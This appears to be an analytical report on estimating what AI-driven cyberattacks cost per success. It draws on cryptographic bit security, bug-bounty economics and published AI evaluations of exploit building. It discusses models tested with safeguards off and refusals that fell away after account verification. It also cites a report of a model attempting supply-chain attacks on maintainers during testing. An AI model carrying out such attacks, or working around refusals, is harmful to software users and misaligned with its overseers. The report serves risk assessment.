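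Liu and colleagues had predicted that three sessions would be best. They based this on the point at which a single session began to improve more slowly than fresh starts would, which was 38 million tokens. They suggest that an approach chosen early in a session is hard to abandon later. To make the prediction, though, they first had to measure long sessions on the same puzzle, where every solution gets a score. An attacker trying to break into a system may get no such score along the way.

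### Larger budgets in cyber tests

AISI and Irregular tested the effect of longer attempts at hacking tasks in a joint study published in March 2026. Each ran some of its private tests on models released through November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the agent's history to let it work past the model's normal memory limit.

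Success rates kept rising as the token budget grew, especially for the newer models. In AISI's tests, they rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. With a limit of 10 million tokens, AISI would have missed successes on about 8% of its tasks.

Individual attempts were still fairly cheap. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, they cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

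On subsets of difficult challenges, the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew. When the budget is too small, almost every attempt ends before it can succeed, but past a certain point the extra money goes mostly to attempts that already contain a fatal mistake or have followed a dead end.

Logarithmic growth is enough to produce this dip. In the invented example below, successes begin at 1 million tokens, each doubling of the tokens adds 5 percentage points to the success rate, and a million tokens cost $0.20.

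| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | $7.89 |
| 4 million | 10% | $7.63 |
| 8 million | 15% | $9.74 |
| 16 million | 20% | $13.88 |
| 32 million | 25% | $20.99 |

Of these budgets, 4 million tokens gives the lowest cost per success, although the success rate is still climbing at 32 million. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for this minimum to estimate capability without overspending. That makes sense for finding that cost, but a test that stopped there could miss successes on the hardest tasks, which models solve only with much larger budgets.

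AISI and Irregular couldn't say precisely how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them. They had enough attempts to show that larger budgets help, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely, so the curves might shift with more data. The result also may not carry over to other kinds of work. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on SWE-Bench Pro from 16 million to 30 million tokens, the success rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

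A curve that pools several tasks also can't show when to restart on any one of them. Suppose every task had its own constant chance of success per dollar. Restarting would not change the cost of breaking a given target, but the pooled cost per success would still rise with the budget because the easy tasks would finish first. Zhao finds the same problem in studies of how AI success declines with task length, where a mix of tasks with constant failure rates can look like a failure rate that falls as the work goes on. The rise in the pooled curve does give a wide-net attacker, who can switch to a new target, a reason to stop early, but a single-target attacker would need the curve for that one target. Evaluators could publish a separate curve for each task, though each would rest on only a few successes.

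## How have cryptographers and security economists measured the cost of a break?

Cryptographers also divide the resources an attack needs by its chance of success, but they usually count computing steps instead of dollars. The numbers are enormous, so they state them as powers of two. A scheme has *n* bits of security if, for every possible attack, the running time *T* divided by the success probability *ε* is at least 2ⁿ. Fischlin and Gkoumas, in *Bit Security of Quantum Key Search*, describe this as a more rigorous form of the older rule that any attacker should expect to need at least 2ⁿ steps.

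### Security in bits

Suppose a secret key consists of 128 random bits, and the only way to find it is to guess and check.

| Attack | Steps (*T*) | Chance of success (*ε*) | *T*/*ε* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try one key | 1 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸ |
| Try about a million keys | 2²⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁸ | 2¹²⁸ |
| Try every key | 2¹²⁸ | 1 | 2¹²⁸ |

The ratio of steps to success probability is the same however soon the attacker gives up. A shortcut that took 2⁵⁰ steps and worked with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ would have a ratio of 2⁹⁰, so the scheme would have at most 90 bits of security, even though the shortcut would almost never work.

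This is the earlier formula *c*/*p*, with steps in place of dollars. Watanabe and Yasunaga (2021), in *Bit Security as Computational Cost for Winning Games with High Probability*, derive it the same way, from an attacker who needs about 1/*ε* runs of *T* steps each. They require a 99% chance of winning, which takes about 4.6 times as many runs. Cryptographers ignore this factor because it adds only about two bits, but it would matter to an attacker paying in dollars, whose bill would be about 4.6 times as large.

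The formula suits problems whose answers the attacker can check. *Bit Security* (Micciancio and Schultz-Wu, 2024) calls it well established for "verifiable" search problems, such as forging a digital signature. Anyone with the public key can test a forgery, so the attacker can discard failures and stop at the first success. Watanabe and Yasunaga's version is looser because their attacker wins if a correct answer appears anywhere in a list of outputs. Such a list is of little use to an attacker who has a million candidate passwords but only three login attempts.

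Their attacker also faces a new, randomly generated problem on every run and, much like a wide-net attacker, has to solve only one. An attack that instantly breaks one key in a million and never breaks the rest would limit the scheme to about 20 bits of security, although nearly every user would be safe from it. The earlier example of weak and strong systems had the same gap, between $20 for any success and $505 for breaking every system.

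### Telling two cases apart

Sometimes the attacker only needs to tell two cases apart, for example whether an encrypted message says "buy" or "sell". A coin flip gives the right answer half the time, so *T*/*ε* would be about 2. Every cipher would then have about one bit of security, even the one-time pad, which reveals nothing about the message it hides.

Cryptographers therefore measure the attack's advantage over guessing, δ = 2*ε* − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for an attack that is always right. Suppose an attack is right 51% of the time, so δ is 0.02. The attacker runs it on many encryptions of the same message and takes the majority answer. After *N* runs, right answers lead wrong ones by *N* × δ on average, but luck shifts that lead by around √*N* in either direction. The lead becomes reliable only when *N* is well above 1/δ², which is 2,500 here. The attacker needs about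 13,500 runs to be 99% sure of the majority answer. Estimating the total time as *T*/*ε* would have allowed for only about two runs, and *T*/δ for fifty.

Squaring the advantage is too generous to the cipher if the attack sometimes knows the answer. Compare two attacks:

- One always gives an answer and is right 50.5% of the time.
- The other spots a telltale sign in 1% of runs and is then always right. In the remaining runs it knows nothing, and if it had to guess, it would also be right 50.5% of the time overall.

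The attacker needs about 10,000 runs of the first attack but only about 100 of the second, because seeing the sign once settles the question. The second attack needs fewer runs only if it can report failure when it hasn't seen the sign. *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives* (Micciancio and Walter, 2018) therefore lets attacks declare failure. Its measure of advantage is approximately the share of runs that produce an answer, multiplied by the square of the advantage in those runs. This gives 0.0001 for the first attack and 0.01 for the second.

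Watanabe and Yasunaga instead count how many runs it would take to identify the right case with high probability, such as 99%. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu proved that the two definitions are equivalent, filling a gap in an earlier proof. Under either definition, a coin flip has no advantage and an infinite cost. This avoids the problem Erol and colleagues had, where random guessing gave a useless model a low cost.

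### Schechter's cost to break

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) wanted to measure the security of ordinary software the way cryptographers measure the security of ciphers, but in money. Buyers could not tell which of two products was more secure, so software companies competed on lists of security features and had little reason to fix underlying weaknesses. Schechter proposed comparing products by their cost to break, which he defined as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability".

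The word "anyone" means that a single specialist who can break the system cheaply sets the figure, just as the best attack sets a cipher's bit security. Schechter's measure also includes the cost of discovering the weakness, whereas bit security counts only the computation needed to run an attack.

Schechter suggests, for example, that a system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief seeking money. He notes in a footnote that this assumes the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A thief who pays $1,000 once and then steals $100 from each victim breaks even on the tenth. If each theft also costs $20 to carry out, the thief first profits on the thirteenth. If the $1,000 pays for finding a flaw in a program with a million users, that cost could fall to a tenth of a cent per victim.

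The footnote matters for AI evaluations too. Irregular's figure of $965 for the network attack is the average cost per success when the model starts from scratch each time. That may be about what an attacker would spend per target if each target needs a new attack. But if the first success produces an exploit that works elsewhere, attacking later victims could cost far less. Evaluators could measure this by giving the model its own successful solution and recording what it costs to repeat the attack on a similar system.

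### Measuring by reward

Schechter thought a market could reveal the cost to break. A company that wanted to show a rival's product was weak would offer a reward for the first working exploit against it. If a tester sold one for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same amount, so the cost to break was at most $5,000.

That inference assumes the tester would have sold to a criminal at the same price. Many would refuse, or would charge more for the legal risk. The reward can also be lower than the cost of the search. If 100 hobbyists each spend $200 worth of time searching and one of them sells an exploit for $5,000, the group has spent $20,000 worth of time to produce it. The $5,000 is still the right figure for a criminal who can buy from hobbyists, but a criminal who had to do the search would probably spend more.

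The upper bound holds only until the rival fixes the flaw. To keep the bound valid, Schechter proposed that a trusted third party confirm the purchase without revealing the flaw to the rival. This proposal is hard to justify because it would leave the rival's customers exposed to a flaw that someone had already found.

A company could put a lower bound on the cost of breaking its product by offering a standing reward for every new vulnerability and fixing each one reported. Once the reports stopped, it could claim that a break costs at least the reward, since anyone able to find a flaw for less would have collected the money.

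This second inference is weaker. Schechter points out that the reward exceeds the offer of any criminal who would pay less, but a criminal might offer more, or might find a flaw and use it. Suppose a gang can find a flaw for $10,000 and make $1 million from it. A $50,000 reward won't tempt the gang to report it. If honest testers are less skilled and find nothing, the company will conclude that a break costs at least $50,000, which is five times the true cost. An unclaimed reward is good evidence of what a break costs only if honest testers are about as capable as the criminals, know about the reward and bother to look.

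Published prices show how much more a seller can earn from an exploit broker than from the software's maker. In 2024, Google raised its top reward for a flaw in its Chrome browser to $250,000. The same year, Crowdfense, a broker that buys exploits for resale, mainly to governments, advertised up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit. The two offers may not have covered identical work, and a broker also pays for secrecy. Still, someone who could break Chrome for $100,000 would have had a strong financial reason not to tell Google.

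These prices are also a poor guide to what an exploit costs to make. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes how the security company XBOW built what the headline calls a "$250,000" Chrome exploit in six days. If $250,000 is what a buyer would pay, six days of work with a public model may have cost much less. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, reports in *The falling cost of a hack* that a model found one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine for $4.24. Finding a flaw is only part of building an exploit, however.

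For much software, reports of new flaws may never stop long enough to give a lower bound on the cost of a break. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures of software flaws doubled in 2026. That total covers all kinds of software, so reports may still have stopped for some individual products.

Schechter's own example of a lower bound was the prize of up to $200,000 that the company RSA offered for breaking keys used in its encryption system. Winning required factoring a large number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to give it. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* describes how researchers factored one of the numbers after the challenge ended in 2007, too late to claim its $50,000 prize. The work took the equivalent of 2,000 years on a single-core computer.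 At that rate, the prize would have paid less than a third of a cent per hour of computing. The lower bound was probably correct, but it was so far below the real cost that the lack of a winner was little evidence of how much a break would cost.

Schechter suggests starting the reward low and raising it over time, so the company doesn't have to guess the right amount. The tester who can find a flaw most cheaply can't wait long for a higher reward, because another tester will claim it once it covers their own costs. The price should therefore settle between the lowest cost and the second lowest. This works well when several testers have similar costs. But if one tester has an AI agent that can find the flaw for $1,000 and everyone else would need $50,000, the company might pay almost $50,000 and overestimate the cost to break by a factor of nearly fifty.

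### The best attack so far

The definition of bit security covers every possible attack, but cryptographers can calculate it only from the attacks they know. Watanabe and Yasunaga note that most schemes rest on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. A scheme's published security level is therefore an upper limit, which someone may lower at any time by finding a better attack.

This happened in 2026 to HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In May, the US standards agency NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* (2026) that it had chosen HAWK as one of nine candidates for further study after 18 months of evaluation. But NIST thought HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" needed to be better understood, according to a post quoting it in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), a public mailing list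 discussion.

Ten weeks later, the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and that the model found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000 in usage fees. The researcher guiding the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

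The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength in bits. This reduces the work needed for a break to its square root, so a scheme that went from 128 bits to 64 would take 2⁶⁴ times less work to break. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Green (2026) explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that HAWK's designers had provided a weakened version as a challenge, and that the attack on it runs in a few hours.

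Anthropic considers the larger versions of HAWK still impractical to attack. But users would need keys twice as long to restore the original level of security, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to The Hacker News (2026).

HAWK was no stronger in May than in July; only the estimate of its strength changed. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, finds it especially concerning that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and mostly extended well-known tools. Two years without a break had shown only that reviewers hadn't found one with the effort they had made.

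The $100,000 is the cost of discovering the attack, and 2³⁸ is the amount of computation needed to run it against one small key. Schechter's measure would include both for the first attacker. Later attackers could read the published paper and pay only for the computation.

The $100,000 is also not the expected cost of finding an attack like this, because Anthropic ran its model against other ciphers too, and several of those searches produced only small improvements. An expected cost per success would have to include the spending on every search, including any that found nothing. The fee also leaves out people's time. A separate attack, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, cost about the same in usage fees, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Checking the HAWK attack was much easier because they could run it and see whether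 it recovered a key.

More estimates may soon fall. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had discovered, while testing unreleased models, that certain cryptographic methods used to secure internet traffic are weaker than experts had thought. The problem lies in the mathematics behind these methods, and the companies say that the weaknesses "have always existed". The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer cryptography years earlier than planned.

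A new attack lowers the cost of a break only if it is cheaper than every earlier one. Anthropic's model also found a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind the newer standards. The *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from CIRG, a group that reviews such discoveries, found that at the key sizes now in use the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, so for now an attacker would still choose an older method. The new attack matters because security against it would grow slowly as keys get longer.

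### Using these measures for AI

AI evaluators can borrow the habit of treating every measured cost as an upper limit, since an attacker may have a better setup. It would make sense to report the lowest cost from any setup they tried, as cryptographers do with attacks, and how much they spent looking for a cheaper one.

Cryptographers also leave much larger safety margins than AI evaluators could. In September 2026, someone factored RSA-260, a number from the old RSA challenge. Cook puts its security at 74 bits in *New RSA number factored*. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu give 128 bits as the usual minimum for computational security. Breaking a 128-bit scheme takes about 18 quadrillion (2⁵⁴) times as much work as breaking a 74-bit one. If a 128-bit scheme lost 26 bits, as HAWK-256 did, it would still have 102. A hundredfold margin on an evaluator's dollar threshold would be less than seven bits.

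The calculation itself is harder to transfer because cryptography has a fixed target. HAWK's specification is public, and the same random procedure produces every key of a given size, so an estimate for one key usually applies to the others. A company's network has its own software, settings and defenders, and may change between attempts. Repeated attempts are also less independent than in the cryptographers' definitions, as the coding-agent results showed.

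Cryptographers also fix the model of computation. They choose a unit of work, such as one step of a standard algorithm, so an attack that takes 2³⁸ steps today will still take 2³⁸ steps in ten years, however cheap computers become. AI evaluations have no equivalent unit, because a million tokens from one model may accomplish much more than a million from another. Comparing two costs per success therefore requires knowing the date, AI model and setup for each.

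Cryptographers have a fixed target and a fixed unit of measurement, so they can calculate probabilities far too small to observe. For example, a million guesses at a 128-bit key have about a 2⁻¹⁰⁸ chance of finding it. AI evaluators have to count successes, so they can't measure costs far above their own budgets.

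## What have AI cyber evaluations found a success to cost?

Published costs for a success in AI cyber tests range from less than a dollar to about $20,000, or $100,000 if the search that broke HAWK is included. Much of the spread comes from differences in what evaluators counted as a success and how much they gave the model to start with. Retrieving a flag from a system with a planted weakness is cheap, while finding a serious unreported flaw or building an exploit that takes over a machine costs far more.

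### Exploits built from published fixes

When a software company fixes a flaw, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong. Computers that haven't installed the fix stay open to attack, often for weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of exploiting such flaws with Anthropic's models in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. They chose 21 flaws from January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and gave each model three attempts per flaw. An exploit counted if it gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

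Claude Mythos Preview built exploits for eight of the flaws that gave it full control of the machine. The usage fees came to $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. The model also used 18 flaws to crash the machine for a total of $2,200, or about $122 each, so full control cost about 16 times as much as a crash.

Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the machine with 15 of the flaws, nearly as many as Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 came close to a full exploit in several attempts but never completed one. The two models would have scored similarly on an evaluation that measured only crashes.

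The $2,000 is a cost per flaw exploited, which may be higher than the cost per successful attempt. Xiao and colleagues made three attempts at each flaw and counted one exploit even if all three worked. The eight exploits could therefore represent 8 to 24 successes in 63 attempts, which would put the expected cost per success between $654 and $1,963. The $15,700 total presumably covers the failed attempts, though the researchers don't say so outright. They also don't say whether it includes the $2,200 for crashes. If it doesn't, each exploit cost about $2,240.

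The sample of 21 flaws is also small. The Wilson interval for a success rate of 8 out of 21 is 21% to 59%, which would put the cost of exploiting another flaw of this kind between about $1,300 and $3,600. The 13 flaws that Mythos Preview failed to exploit may still be exploitable, because three failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 63%.

Even the top of that range is low by past standards. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. A month of a specialist's pay would be several times $2,000, though some of that month may have been spent waiting.

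Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on 18 patched flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' JavaScript code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits in about 12 hours, Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. The study gives no dollar cost, but each attempt had a budget of 3 million tokens. Mythos Preview made 54 attempts to cause a crash, then 42 attempts to exploit the 14 flaws for which it had a crash. It therefore used at most 288 million tokens in all, or 36 million per exploit built.

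They also repeated the crash test 50 times per flaw with three of the models. Mythos Preview succeeded all 50 times on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one. For Mythos Preview, a success on those seven flaws therefore costs essentially the same as one attempt. This reliability matters most to an attacker with a single target, who can't count on a second try.

### Searches for unknown flaws

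An attacker can learn from a published fix that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. Without one, the attacker has to pay for a search. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system common in firewalls and routers. The search cost under $20,000. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old and lets an attacker crash machines over a network.

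The attempt that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that the number "only makes sense with full hindsight". As on Irregular's network challenge, the cost of a success has to include the failed attempts, which brings the total to as much as 400 times the $50 figure.

The $20,000 figure also depends on a choice made in hindsight. Besides the main flaw, the thousand attempts produced several dozen lesser findings, and the researchers chose the most serious finding to describe after seeing them all. If every finding counts as a success and there were three dozen, each cost about $550. If only flaws as serious as the main one count, there was one success in a thousand attempts, and the Wilson range for its cost is roughly $3,500 to $113,000. An evaluator could avoid this ambiguity by deciding before starting how severe a flaw must be to count.

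A similar search of FFmpeg, a program that most large video services rely on, took several hundred attempts, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. Carlini and colleagues describe one that had gone unnoticed for 16 years, which they think would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

They also give costs for two exploits that take full control of a Linux machine using flaws that were already public. One cost under $1,000 and took half a day, and the other cost under $2,000 and took less than a day. The model had picked 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 and built an exploit for more than half of them, and the researchers wrote up two of the best. If failures cost about as much as successes, the expected cost per success, counting failed attempts, could be nearly twice these amounts. Both exploits depend on a permission that most hardened machines switch off.

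Attacking the Linux kernel from another computer was much harder. Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but failed to exploit any of them after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues don't say what the scans cost. If there were 3,000 at $20 each, the average for the OpenBSD attempts, they cost $60,000, and by the rule of three the expected cost of a success would be $20,000 or more.

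### 181 exploits against two

The largest gap between two models comes from an older Firefox test. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox 147 into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

The cost of each model's attempts was not reported, so we can estimate only the ratio between their costs per exploit. If both models made the same number of attempts at the same cost, an exploit from Mythos Preview would be about 90 times cheaper. For example, if each model made 300 attempts at a hypothetical $10 each, an exploit would cost $1,500 with Opus 4.6 and about $17 with Mythos Preview. If each Mythos Preview attempt cost ten times as much as an Opus 4.6 attempt, an exploit from Mythos Preview would still be about nine times cheaper. None of these estimates covers a complete attack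 on a Firefox user, because the test left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer.

Anthropic still used this test for Claude Mythos 5.1, which did substantially better than Claude Opus 5. But an attacker may not need a Mythos model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The Windows study tested only Anthropic's models, so its $2,000 is an upper limit, and a competitor's model might already succeed for less.

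### Challenges with a flag

Tests with a hidden flag give the lowest costs. Wiz Research and Irregular tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten web challenges based on real security failures. The models solved nine. Six cost less than $1 per success and the other three between $1 and $10. Companies pay bounties for reports of flaws, and the study lists bounties totaling $80,300 for seven of the nine. One success on each of those seven would have cost less than $34 in total.

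That comparison favors the models, because a bounty also pays for searching systems that turn out to have no flaw, whereas in the study an experienced tester had already solved every challenge to make sure it was fair.

OpenAI reports that Irregular's average cost per success with GPT-5.2 was $3.70 for simulated network attacks, $10.80 for finding and exploiting flaws, and $12.90 for evading security tools. The model succeeded in every attempt at the network attacks, so $3.70 is also the average cost of an attempt. All three averages are far below the $224 and $965 that Irregular measured on its two harder examples.

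More recent results from Irregular compare models without giving dollar amounts. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real, current software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular reports a lower cost for Astra's successful runs, but the cost of failing on the other 140 challenges could easily outweigh the saving. OpenAI likewise reports that Astra exploited recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine far more often than Sol, with far fewer output tokens, but doesn't convert the tokens into money.

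### Attack and defence on the same budget

Defenders also pay for tokens. In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues ran the same models on attack and defence tasks under the same spending caps. The attack tasks were the Cybench challenges. In the defence tasks, the models searched a company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two recorded incidents, a website defacement and a ransomware infection. They could also use paid outside lookups, such as the ownership history of a web address, and the cost of these was included in the total.

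The table gives the cost per correct result, calculated from their totals for all three rounds. Every model had a cap of $2.10 per attempt.

| Model | Attack: success rate | Attack: cost per success | Defence: share correct | Defence: cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | $0.39 | 90.3% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | $0.44 | 93.5% | $0.34 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | $0.48 | 82.8% | $0.56 |
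| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | $1.06 | 96.8% | $0.32 |

Opus 4.8 was the most expensive of these models for attack and the cheapest for defence, so Cybench cost is a poor guide to choosing a model for defence. The table can't show whether attack or defence is cheaper overall, because a correct answer about an old incident doesn't stop a new one, and a defender may need dozens of answers to understand a single break-in.

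Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra money helps attackers more than defenders. Raising Opus 4.8's spending cap from $0.80 to $2.10 increased its attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points and its defence score by only 2.6. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's defence cap to $4.20 made no clear difference. GPT-5.5 was an exception, gaining 2.6 points on attack and 6.9 on defence, so the pattern may depend on the model.

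The defence costs are probably too low. Splunk, which makes log-search software, released the data and questions in 2017, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. Without access to the logs, GPT-5.5 earned 55% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50%. The attack costs could be too low for the same reason, because Cybench challenges come from past competitions. The totals also leave out servers, storage and the time analysts would spend checking the answers.

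### The figures side by side

| Task | Model | Attempts | Spending | Successes | Cost per success | Verifier | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most serious OpenBSD flaw | Mythos Preview | About 1,000 | Under $20,000 | 1 | Under $20,000 | Review by a model, then by people | Reviewers' time |
| FFmpeg flaws | Mythos Preview | Several hundred | About $10,000 | Several | Unclear | Memory-error detector | Building an exploit |
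| Full control of Windows | Mythos Preview | 63 | $15,700 | 8 flaws | About $1,960 | Check of user privileges, then review by a model | A way onto the machine |
| Windows crash | Mythos Preview | 63 | $2,200 | 18 flaws | About $122 | Repeat crash on a fresh machine | Everything after the crash |
| Full control of Linux | Mythos Preview | Not given | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 | 2 selected | Unknown | Running the exploit | Failures on other flaws |
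| Firefox 147 exploit | Opus 4.6 | Several hundred | Not given | 2 | Unknown | Automated grader | Browser sandbox |
| Firefox 147 exploit | Mythos Preview | Not given | Not given | 181 | Unknown | Automated grader | Browser sandbox |
| Network, exploitation and evasion challenges | GPT-5.2 | Not given | Not given | Not given | $3.70, $10.80 and $12.90 | Flag | Unsolved challenges |
| Web challenges | Three models | Not given | Not given | 9 of 10 challenges | Under $1 to $10 | Flag | Finding the target |
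| Cybench | GPT-5.5 | 117 | $42.47 | 110 | $0.39 | Flag | Servers and staff |

Only three rows give exact figures for attempts, spending and successes, and in two of those a success is a flaw found rather than a successful attempt. Every row has some kind of verifier, usually an automatic one.

### What belongs in an attacker's bill

Like Schechter's thief, an attacker pays some costs once and others again for every victim. Building an exploit is a one-off cost, as are choosing a flaw to work on and setting up the software around the model. Finding a vulnerable computer, getting the exploit onto it and staying hidden are costs that recur. Let *F* be the total of the one-off costs, *v* the cost of trying the finished exploit on one target, and *r* the share of those tries that work. For *m* victims, the average cost per victim is

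*F*/*m* + *v*/*r*

Suppose an attacker spends $2,000 on model fees to develop an exploit and $8,000 on staff time and tools, and that each attempt to use it costs $5 and works one time in ten. Compromising a single victim then costs $10,050 on average, while compromising a thousand costs $60 each. With a thousand victims, halving the model fees would save $1 per victim, while doubling the success rate would save $25.

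The Windows, OpenBSD and FFmpeg figures all belong in *F*. The capture-the-flag challenges mix the two kinds of cost, because the model works out the attack and also carries it out on a single system.

An exploit built from a published fix has fewer potential victims as time passes. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of their computers and forces a restart on day 11. At the speed that Xiao and colleagues measured, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those computers received the fix. The attacker would then have about a week and a half to spread *F* over victims who update promptly, and much longer for those who don't, such as hospitals with old medical devices.

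### Omissions that make the true cost higher

The eight Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the victim's computer, so an attacker would first need another way in, perhaps a second exploit or a stolen password. Xiao and colleagues chose flaws of this type because a grader can check the result automatically. They say that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and resources.

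Nobody has published a good cost estimate for those steps. The $12.90 for evasion comes from self-contained exercises, and OpenAI notes that even its simulated networks lack the monitoring that might interrupt a real attack. Wiz Research and Irregular describe one real case, in which they investigated how an intruder had entered a customer's system. An AI agent worked for an hour, made about 500 tool calls and found nothing. A human investigator searched more widely and found the entry point in about five minutes.

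Tests are also often run with defences switched off. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra took 29 hours to build a browser exploit, but the investigators then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the exploit took another 12 hours. If cost is proportional to time, the finished exploit cost about 40% more than the first version.

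A model in a test can also rerun its exploit until it works. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get only one chance to use a real exploit, so buyers value reliable ones. Making an exploit reliable increases *F*, but also *r*.

Staff time is harder to judge. Carlini and colleagues spent several days checking and writing up their two Linux exploits, and they hired security professionals to review the flaws they reported. A criminal who only needs a working exploit could skip most of this. Carlini and colleagues also describe engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Someone still had to build the test software, which Xiao and colleagues partly reused from earlier work with Firefox's maker. For an attacker who builds many exploits,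 that work would add little time to each.

An attacker also needs access to the model. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public, and Xiao and colleagues tested the company's public models with the safeguards turned off. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of the Cybench challenges. After their account passed an OpenAI verification check, the model's success rate rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, though they caution that other things may have changed between the two runs. A criminal would have to obtain a verified account or find a way past the refusals, and none of these evaluations estimates what either would cost.

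### Omissions that make it lower

An attacker can stop once an exploit works, but the Windows test included three attempts at each flaw. If the first attempt succeeded for each of the eight exploited flaws, 16 of the 63 attempts were unnecessary. Leaving them out would cut the cost per exploit by about a quarter, to roughly $1,460.

The attacker may also need only one exploit and could save money by starting with the easiest flaw. Microsoft's own ratings would be a poor guide to which flaw is easiest. The company had judged exploitation less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 flaws, but Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 13 of those and took full control with one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

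Evaluators can define success more strictly than attackers would. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 flaws that Cheng and colleagues used, gives the model a particular flaw and credits it only for exploiting that one. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times under this rule but captured 226 flags when any route was allowed. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw let them in, so their cost per success would be about 30% lower with Mythos Preview and almost 60% lower with Opus 4.6, which went from 15 successes to 36.

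All the dollar figures are based on the normal price for tokens. An attacker using a stolen account pays less, and a better agent program might need fewer attempts.

Most of the savings anyone can estimate are only a quarter to a half, while the omitted costs of entry, delivery and concealment could be many times the model's fees. So $2,000 is probably much too low a price for a single-target attacker's break-in. For a wide-net attacker who can use one exploit on thousands of unpatched machines, that $2,000 comes to a dollar or two per victim, and the cost of reaching each machine matters more.

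## What if the attacker cannot tell whether an attempt worked?

Nearly every cost in the last section comes from a test in which a flag, a crash or a change in user privileges immediately showed that an attempt had worked. Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success assumes that the attacker can check each attempt just as reliably, and for free. Outside a test, checking an attempt may cost more than making it, and the check may be wrong.

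### The price of a check

Suppose a check is always right and costs *v*. The attacker has to check the failures as well as the successes, so each attempt really costs *c* + *v*, and the expected cost per success is

(*c* + *v*)/*p*

The table applies this to attempts with a 1% success rate, first at $1 each and then at 10 cents.

| Cost of a check | Cost per success at $1 per attempt | Cost per success at $0.10 per attempt |
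|---|---|---|
| Free | $100 | $10 |
| $0.10 | $110 | $20 |
| $10 | $1,100 | $1,010 |
| $1,000 | $100,100 | $100,010 |

If checking whether an attempt worked costs 10 cents, making attempts ten times cheaper cuts the attacker's total cost by about four-fifths. If each check costs $1,000, the same price drop saves $90 out of roughly $100,000. Doubling the success rate would halve the total cost in either case, so when checks are expensive, a more skilled model is more worrying than a cheaper one.

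### False alarms

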